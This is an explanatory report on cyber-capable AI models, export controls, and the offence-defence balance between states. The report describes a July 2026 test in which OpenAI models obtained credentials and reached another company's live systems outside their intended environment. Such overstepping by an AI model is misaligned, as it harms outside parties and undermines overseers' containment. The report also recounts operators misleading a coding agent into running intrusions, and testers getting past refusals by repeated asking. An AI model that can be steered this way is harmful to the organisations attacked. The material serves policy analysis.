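# The spread of cyber-capable AI models among states: export controls and the balance between attack and defence

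## Models that find software flaws and how they reach other states

A cyber-capable AI model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or carry an attack through a network step by step, with little human help. In April 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, released models that did this well enough to prompt international warnings, and developers elsewhere, especially in China, are some months behind. An intelligence service can use such a model to break into foreign networks, and a software company can use it to find and fix flaws in its own code. A rule that keeps the model from a government's rivals therefore also takes a means of defence away from everyone else it covers.

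States have long used export controls to slow the spread of military technology. Whether these controls can also slow the spread of AI models depends a good deal on practical details, starting with what happens to a software flaw after someone finds it.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a company sells a remote-access gateway, the device through which an office's staff log in from home, and one of its programmers has left out a check. Anyone who sends the gateway an oddly formed request gets in without a password. The omission is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. It may be years before anyone notices the flaw, and until then no exploit exists.

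If things go well, a friendly researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does. Some researchers work for the vendor. Others work alone and report flaws to the vendor privately, often through a bug bounty, which pays for each valid report. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a *patch* to fix it. The flaw also gets an entry in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which gives each disclosed flaw a number and a date and usually names the finder. Each customer's gateways stay vulnerable until that customer installs the patch.

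An attacker can get ahead of the defenders at several points along this path. If the attacker finds the flaw before a fix exists, it is a *zero-day*, and customers can do little except switch the gateway off or watch it closely. After defenders notice such an attack, the flaw still stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to research that Mosk cites. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of flaws stay open for a very long time. Even when a friendly researcher has already reported a flaw, a second party may find it independently while the vendor is still working on the patch.

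Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Earlier work cited by Mosk found that attacks on a flaw can grow by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. The victims are customers who have not yet installed the patch, and there seem to be many of them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that the AI-run campaigns observed so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Public records are of little help in counting these customers, because they can show when a vendor fixed a flaw but not when, or whether, users installed the fix.

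Still, attackers leave most flaws alone. Before April 2026, they exploited about 1.4% of disclosed vulnerabilities within a month at the large US firms in Mosk's sample. This is presumably partly because a skilled person used to need days or weeks to write a working exploit.

That cost is one half of the *offence-defence balance*, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The balance shifts towards offence when the cost of attacking falls faster than the cost of defending. A new tool that both sides have can shift it either way.

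### What changed in April 2026

The best independent record of what the models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested them since 2023. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. At the start of 2024, the models AISI tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level exercises. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that by late 2025 the figure was about half, and that a model had for the first time completed an expert-level task, which normally requires ten years of experience.

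Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to chosen organisations, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Single exercises are weak evidence of whether a model can sustain an attack, so AISI had also built *The Last Ones*, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

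AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a second round of tests about a month later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten runs each, that difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model. In 3 of 10 runs, the newer version also solved *Cooling Tower*, a range built around industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to solve. The tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress. AISI's suite of narrower tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

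Nobody was monitoring these networks, they lacked much of the defensive software that a real company might run, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

Some observers thought the alarm was overdone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discussed their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public version of GPT-5.5 restricts high-risk cyber uses. GPT-5.5 also doesn't match Mythos Preview on every benchmark. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn recent flaws in a browser component into working exploits, Mosk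 reports a score of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

### The frontier at the end of 2026

Models solved AISI's next hard test, *Zero Energy*, much sooner than its builders had hoped. The test simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Human experts spent five months designing, building and securing it, and they planted no route in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had got through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

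The models started with a network connection and no login, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research department's part of the network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

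AISI notes that a mistake in the set-up let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so the result concerns what an intruder can do after getting in and is poor evidence of whether the models could break in. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff and no live response to incidents. Windows features that protect stored credentials were off for technical reasons. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would not have had the same help.

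On the other hand, the test may understate what AI can do. A human partner or a larger budget would probably have improved the results, and Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He advised dealing with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

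An outside test on real products points in the same direction, though less dramatically. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% on medium ones, up from 15%.

Defenders can buy the same capability. In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI reports that its own cyber model confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, in one automated run. Each flaw let an ordinary user become administrator, and the model drafted a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 a flaw, by the company's account.

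Comparing that figure with the $168 for Zero Energy doesn't settle whether attack or defence is cheaper, because neither price covers the whole job. The attacker's figure leaves out the cost of breaking in from outside and staying ahead of a security team. The defender's leaves out the cost of having people review each patch and of installing it on every machine.

### Weights and access

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called its *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model and alter it.

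The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file. Customers get *hosted access*, which means they send requests over a network and receive answers while the model runs on computers the developer controls or rents. The developer can watch for misuse, block certain requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. It can also sell different products to different customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, introduces a model trained to find and fix flaws and directs security teams to a trusted-access programme for it.

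The developer of an *open-weight* model lets anyone download its weights. This benefits users such as hospitals and ministries, which can run the model on their own machines without sending data to a foreign company, and no developer can later take it away. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can also remove the safeguards and copy the weights onto private systems that nobody monitors, and that the developer can never undo the release. Even when left in place, the safeguards on published models are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

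### What an export control is

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain *items*, which may be machines, software or technical knowledge, abroad without the government's permission, called a *licence*. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on most licence applications for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It asks who the *end user* is, meaning the person or organisation that will finally use the item, and what they will use it for. It may allow a chip to go to a foreign university and refuse the same chip to a foreign army.

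A foreign buyer might resell a chip, so US rules also cover *re-export*, the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A dealer abroad who forwards American chips without a required licence breaks American law. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The US directive of June 2026 required licences before Anthropic's two most advanced models could go to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States.

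Export controls developed around physical goods that customs officers can hold at the dock. A model's weights are a file that a person can send anywhere in the time it takes to upload. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and only prompts and responses cross the border.

### Five routes to the capability

A state can train a model itself or have a company on its territory do it. Either way, this takes many advanced chips and people who know how to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staying at the frontier becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year. They also cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Export controls restrict this route by requiring licences for advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls apply before any model exists, but they don't remove chips a country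 already has or restrict chips it learns to make.

Downloading open weights is far easier. The state needs enough hardware to run the model, which is much less than it would need to train one. The model it gets will be somewhat behind the best closed ones, since AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The only suitable control is a rule that stops or delays publication. The government with authority over the developer has to impose it before the weights are released, so the United States cannot use this control on a company in China.

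A state can also buy hosted access, openly or through a front. The developer can limit this by checking who its customers are and building safeguards into the service, and since June 2026 a government licence may also be required. Anthropic offers no service in China or Russia, and in September 2025 it also barred companies with majority owners in places it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. That same month it detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state.

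According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators told the model it was doing defensive security tests, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the model's findings because it invented some of them. The regional ban and the safeguards did not keep this group out. Anthropic did notice the activity, but it could not have done so if the group had been running open weights on its own machines.

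A state that stole a closed model's weights would gain everything an open release provides, plus the newest model, which it would not have to share. The main protection is the developer's own security, which depends on who can access the weights, how closely the company monitors large transfers, and whether it vets its staff. Criminal law and export law can punish a thief within reach of the courts, but licensing rules do not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights.

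Distillation is another route, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and so gains some of its skill. This requires hosted access to the stronger model and chips for the training, but not the stronger model's weights. Companies try to stop distillation by forbidding it in their terms of use and by looking for accounts that send suspiciously large or systematic sets of questions. They have to find these accounts among a great many ordinary customers. If the developer then publishes its own model's weights, every other state can download a model with the skills gained through distillation.

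## Four views on how states should respond

Governments can try to close these routes, or assume that some will stay open and prepare for the capability to spread. The advice they get falls roughly into four positions: keep the capability from rivals for as long as possible; focus on defence and give defenders the best models; agree on rules and warning channels with rivals; or, for states without a frontier developer, stop relying on someone else's models. Hardly anyone holds just one of these positions. Anthropic, for example, wants strict chip controls, supports talks with Chinese experts, and objected when the US government restricted Anthropic's own models.

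### Deny and delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefly made the case for delay at a financial-services event on 5 May 2026. He said Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Anthropic's, and that companies had about that long to fix the flaws Mythos had found. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports that Mythos had found tens of thousands of flaws, and that Anthropic was keeping them secret because vendors had fixed only a small fraction.

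This plan depends on flaws becoming scarce, which Amodei thinks will happen. He said there are "only so many bugs to find" and that programmers can use models like Mythos to write safer replacement code, so defenders could end up better off than before. He gave the example of the web browser Firefox, in which an earlier model had found roughly 20 flaws and Mythos almost 300 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Firefox is probably a favourable case, since browsers can update themselves, unlike most factory controllers.

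Delay also requires something that governments can withhold, which for Anthropic is mainly chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Harvey (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO* that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

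*2028* argues that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few advanced chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company argues that Chinese developers have stayed close anyway by smuggling American chips or renting them in data centres abroad, and by distilling American models. If the United States and its allies stopped both practices, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with an estimated "at least several months" today. If 2028 then brought a jump in capability as large as Mythos, it would reach China in 2029 or 2030.

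A common objection to export controls is that Chinese developers will learn to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that a shortage slows this kind of progress too, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take chips. Others worry that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that the Chinese government was already spending heavily on one before the controls began, and cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the effort.

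In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants a group of democracies to apply these controls together. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny them to adversaries, and cooperate on AI-led cyber-defence. Other countries could join if they met the group's standards, and he hopes that eventually all of them would. The restrictions are meant to attract new members as well as slow down rivals.

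The US government has gone further and withheld finished models from foreigners. The June directive covered Anthropic's general-use model, Fable 5, and its more specialised Mythos 5. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, writes in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that officials invoked "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and worried that adversaries could use a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic did not think the concern warranted the restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026).

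So a state can favour denying chips and oppose denying access, because the two policies depend on different facts. Denying chips works while the hardware stays scarce, whereas denying access to a model works while the people shut out have nothing similar to switch to, which depends on how many developers can build one. Around the release of Mythos Preview, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 a few weeks later fit badly with that estimate. The claim that few *countries* can build such a model has better support, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China.

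The full argument for denial has four steps:

1. Only a few developers, in very few countries, can build these models.
2. Governments can withhold chips, or the models themselves, from everyone else.
3. Withholding them adds months to the time that rivals need.
4. Defenders use those months to fix flaws that rivals would otherwise have found.

Unlike these four claims, the choice of whom to deny is not a matter of fact. Anthropic wants democracies to lead because it fears what the Chinese government would do with the technology, and because it expects companies in a close race to cut back on safety testing. A government that Washington might one day exclude could accept all four claims and still oppose the policy. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it supports.

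### Strengthen defence and widen access

On 14 June 2026, two days after the directive, a group of security specialists published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking the government to withdraw the directive. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group, and more than 100 experts and company leaders signed the letter.

The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reports. Users could get similar help from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models, and Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The signatories said the jailbreak that alarmed officials had only allowed secure code review, in which the model reads code and points out mistakes. They did not think this should count as an offensive capability.

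If the signatories were right about the alternatives, the directive did little to hinder a foreign attacker, who could use Kimi instead. A hospital's security team in an allied country lost its tool and may have needed time and permission to adopt another. Broadband Breakfast reports that the signatories concluded the restriction could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

The signatories' point about code review is weaker than their claim about alternatives, because an attacker also starts by looking for mistakes in code. They could reply that the attacker still has to turn a mistake into a working exploit, but the models have become good at that too. The claim about alternatives doesn't depend on a distinction between finding mistakes and exploiting them.

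According to RUSI, the signatories also asked officials to commit to an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks in future. This suggests they objected to this restriction and how officials reached it, more than to restrictions in general.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published two weeks later by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes a broader case for defence. It relies on the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, and concludes that within a year anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos.

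Amodei uses nearly the same number. He concludes that governments should protect those months, and lengthen them if they can. The Stimson Center concludes that governments are wasting them by spending time and money on keeping models away from people instead of on defending the systems those models will attack. As an example, it cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian networks. The presidential order of 2 June on AI security did call for better defence, but only vaguely.

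The Stimson Center essay's practical advice begins with patching. Mythos is very good at finding flaws but doesn't solve the problem of fixing them, and the people who handle reports of flaws often can't keep up with those they already have. The essay recommends that governments and companies simplify this work and put more resources where reports pile up. It also suggests monitoring how intruders behave inside a network, which can reveal an attack even when nobody knows which flaw they used to get in.

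The Stimson Center doubts that developers' own safeguards can hold the danger back for long. A model's behaviour is partly random, so even a good safeguard will sometimes fail, and a failure somewhere becomes more likely as more people use the model. The harm from each failure also grows as companies build the model into more important systems.

The history of encryption gives some support to the "it will spread anyway" argument. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and how the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. But encryption needed no scarce hardware, and people who could read the papers could write the software themselves. The precedent therefore applies much better to open weights than to chips or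 to models that stay on a developer's servers.

Part of the objection to restriction is about who controls access to the models, and has little to do with cyber-attacks. On this view it is bad for a few firms and officials to decide who gets which answers, even if they decide well. The government and Anthropic had recently clashed over military use of the company's models, and the Stimson Center worries that officials can use safety controls to discipline a company they dislike. It also worries about the companies. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it quietly switched users to a weaker model if it suspected them of distillation. Researchers protested, and two days after the release the company apologised and made the switch visible.

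Supporters of open models made their own security case in July, after reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two statements. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked for safeguards that depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

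Both sides of that argument had a financial interest in it. Many young companies build their products on open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business is closed models, did not sign and argued the opposite in Washington the same week.

Some who put defence first still expect defenders to struggle. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. It thinks the main danger is that defenders can't keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles to doing so. This is a good reason to spend more on defence, but it also counts against widening access, because if attackers adopt new tools faster, a general release helps them first.

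The case for defence and access rests on the claims that the capability will spread within months whatever governments do, that controls burden defenders more than attackers, that money spent on patching prevents more harm than money spent on restriction, and that defenders gain at least as much as attackers when everyone has the models. Accepting the first three but rejecting the last would lead to a policy of heavy spending on defence with the best models reserved for vetted defenders, which is roughly what Project Glasswing was. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but objects to making such restrictions routine.

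### Negotiate limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another American company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and reject the popular claim that the models had "gone rogue".

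Suppose the models had reached a Chinese power company. Its security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American developer's machines, without knowing whether a government had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way, and he called a hotline "a step in the right direction" (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

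This is the strongest argument for negotiation, because the other policies do little about the problem. Chip controls would not have prevented the accident, and might have made the Chinese government more suspicious. Better defence would have helped the power company, but would not have helped anyone interpret the intrusion. Only the other government can explain what happened, and its explanation is more useful if the two sides have already agreed whom to call.

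The idea has official support in both countries. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry described as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Before their next meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Nicholas Cook, a Hong Kong lawyer who works on the AI industry, argued that a new scandal over chips allegedly smuggled to China made continued dialogue more necessary.

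None of this would limit anyone's models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even for the hotline, both sides would need to agree on what its terms mean. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' report whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

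People in third countries want rules that protect their access to frontier models. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not help a European ministry that has lost its security tools. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work in Britain, propose that like-minded states that produce frontier models and states that depend on them agree on norms for continued access, including emergency exceptions for defenders and mutual restraint in using access as a weapon.

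People disagree about when to negotiate. Anthropic thinks talks with China go best while the United States has a large lead, and Chan made the related point that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve discussions. But a lead could also make agreement harder, because a government that is behind has little reason to accept limits that would keep it there, and one that is ahead may see little need to offer any.

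Negotiation can reduce the danger only if one state's precautions cannot contain it, which the July accident makes easy to believe. Rivals must also want to avoid some of the same outcomes badly enough to share information about them. Each side must be able to verify that the other is complying, unless both would keep the agreement without checks. A hotline may need no checks, since neither government gains much by ignoring a call during a crisis, but a promise not to use models for espionage is much harder to believe.

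### Reduce dependence

Most governments have no frontier developer they can give orders to, so they can't deny a model to anyone else and can lose their own access. The June directive took effect within days and cut off allied governments along with everyone else. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president complained publicly that no European government could rely on a model it might lose from one day to the next.

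Woodward and Rogoyski make the fullest case for treating dependence on foreign AI models as a security problem. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of a country's cyber-defence, but that the state hosting the developer can withdraw them at any time. A country that lost access could still be attacked with models nearly as good, because attackers can download open weights or misuse ordinary accounts.

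A government that can withdraw access can also set conditions for restoring it. Two weeks after the directive, US officials exempted certain trusted partners. A future administration could ask for more in return, such as limits on technical cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms in its AI partnership with the United States.

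Their best precedent is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It ended this practice in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe's decision is the most telling, because Europe was an ally and still didn't think American assurances were enough.

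Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs for large models to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They therefore advise most states not to try, and instead to negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models, keep a fallback model that they can run on their own machines, and employ people who can test and operate both. They would also put basic security first. For a state with little money, they think a pound spent on protecting critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more safety today than a pound spent on training a model, a view close to the Stimson Center's.

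They take seriously the objection that controls on models will fail, so that dependence hardly matters, but they reply that controls fail slowly. A country that goes a year without the best models while attackers' tools improve suffers real harm, even if the restriction eventually collapses. Another objection is that the June episode was a one-off, since the government restored most foreign access within weeks. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, but admit that this generalises from a single case.

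Hurel, writing for RUSI, discusses the same event but focuses more on who makes the decision. Under the order of 2 June, the US government can examine certain models for up to thirty days before any other partner sees them, and the threshold for choosing those models is classified. The arrangement is formally voluntary, but she doubts that a company would feel free to refuse. The European Union can also demand access to models, but under a published law. She wants public criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner, and limits on how much access a government gets and for how long. Formal standards take years, so she would begin with a few minimum rules on disclosure.

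She doubts that countries can become fully independent, but expects them to try. After the cut-off, British defence companies and their partners announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Poorer countries are more likely to build on open-weight models, which are often Chinese. Singapore's national programme already uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A control meant to protect the American lead could therefore increase the number of countries that rely on Chinese technology.

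The case for reducing dependence holds only if defenders need frontier models. If a six-month-old model can do nearly everything a defender requires, a country can download one and need not worry about US policy. But a downloaded model is a poor substitute if defence requires the newest ones. Woodward and Rogoyski take a middle position, arguing that an older model can handle much routine work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but does not put a country on equal terms with an attacker who has a better one.

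### The disputed premises

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as whether democracies should lead and how much power a few companies should have. Evidence won't settle them. The following eight are about facts:

- How long is the lag? Amodei said six to twelve months in May. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said six to nine in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios also cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely caught up in general quality. A lead in general quality and a lead in cyber skill may be quite different. If the second is only a few weeks, delay has very little to protect.
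- Do chip controls make the lag longer? Anthropic believes that tighter ones could stretch it to one or two years. The case for putting defence first assumes that they can't change it enough to matter.
- Can a government control weights and hosted access? Denial requires it to stop theft, distillation and customers who lie about who they are. Dependent states fear that the controls will work well enough to shut out honest users, whether or not they stop anyone else.
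- How many suppliers are there? If several companies in more than one country offer similar models, withholding one achieves little, and a state that loses access can go elsewhere.
- What happens when many states search for flaws? They may keep finding the same ones, so that each patch takes a weapon away from several attackers at once. Or they may find different ones, and a defender who has fixed everything Mythos found will still be open to the next model. Amodei's hope that the flaws will run out depends on this.
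- How much is a head start worth? Project Glasswing gave chosen defenders the model first. That is useful if they find and fix important flaws before attackers get something similar, and much less so if the flaws that attackers use are old ones for which patches already exist.
- How fast can defenders patch? A delay of nine months is plenty for an organisation that installs fixes within days. An organisation that takes years would hardly notice it.
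- Can states enforce an agreement, or at least tell when someone breaks it? A hotline asks little of either side. Limits on what a government does with its models would require each side to learn about software that the other runs in secret.

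## How far other countries' models trail in cyber skill

Amodei estimated the lag at six to twelve months and Sacks at six to nine, but both had a stake in the answer. Over the summer of 2026, government testers and research groups published measurements, mostly of Chinese open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely.

### How testers measure a lag

To measure the lag, testers give the trailing model a set of tasks, find the earliest frontier model that did about as well, and count the time between the two release dates. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its cyber skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind.

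A model's lag can be measured only after it has caught up with the leader. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 matched 4.3 months later. It isn't obvious whether 4.3 months was the gap when o1-preview appeared or when R1 did. For the newest frontier model, we can only count the months since its release.

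Luck also tends to make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score is more likely than most to have benefited from chance, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so the closed model's date tends to be too early. Release dates are only a rough guide anyway, since a developer may use a model privately for months before releasing it and a government may never announce one.

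How much weaker the follower is depends on how fast the frontier is moving as well as on the lag in months. AISI measures the frontier by the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the doubling time is D and the lag is L, the frontier model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can. At AISI's rate, a lag of four months means tasks 1.8 times as long, and a lag of seven months means 2.8 times. In November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, at which the same lags would mean tasks only 1.4 and 1.8 times as long.

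### The AI Security Institute's study

AISI's study of July 2026 compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. AISI chose these two because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of the tasks could be done by someone with a technical background and little security experience, and eight required at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write) each.

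GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

The second part used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them.

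AISI's overall estimate of the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

Lyptus Research, which also measures how long a cyber task models can do, found a similar lag of about 5.7 months on a set of 291 tasks, The Decoder reports. There is less agreement on whether open-weight models are closer in cyber skill than in general ability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's general ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability, compared with four in cyber skill. Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, but its cyber index shows a lag of six to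 seven months for the best open-weight model. A general quality ranking, such as the one in Stanford's AI Index, is therefore a poor substitute for a cyber test.

AISI warned that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the jump of April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before that jump, and catching up with later ones might take longer.

### What the open models cost to run

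AISI also compared prices. The figures per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model and its closed match | One network run of 100 million tokens | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its costs may have differed. A state that runs an open model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity instead.

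A country whose models are cheap to run can make up some of the lag by giving them more tokens per task. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the fivefold increase in tokens was worth about ten months of progress. An open model may not gain as much, and a rival with a closed model can also spend more. But an intelligence service focused on one target can afford a larger budget than any benchmark allows.

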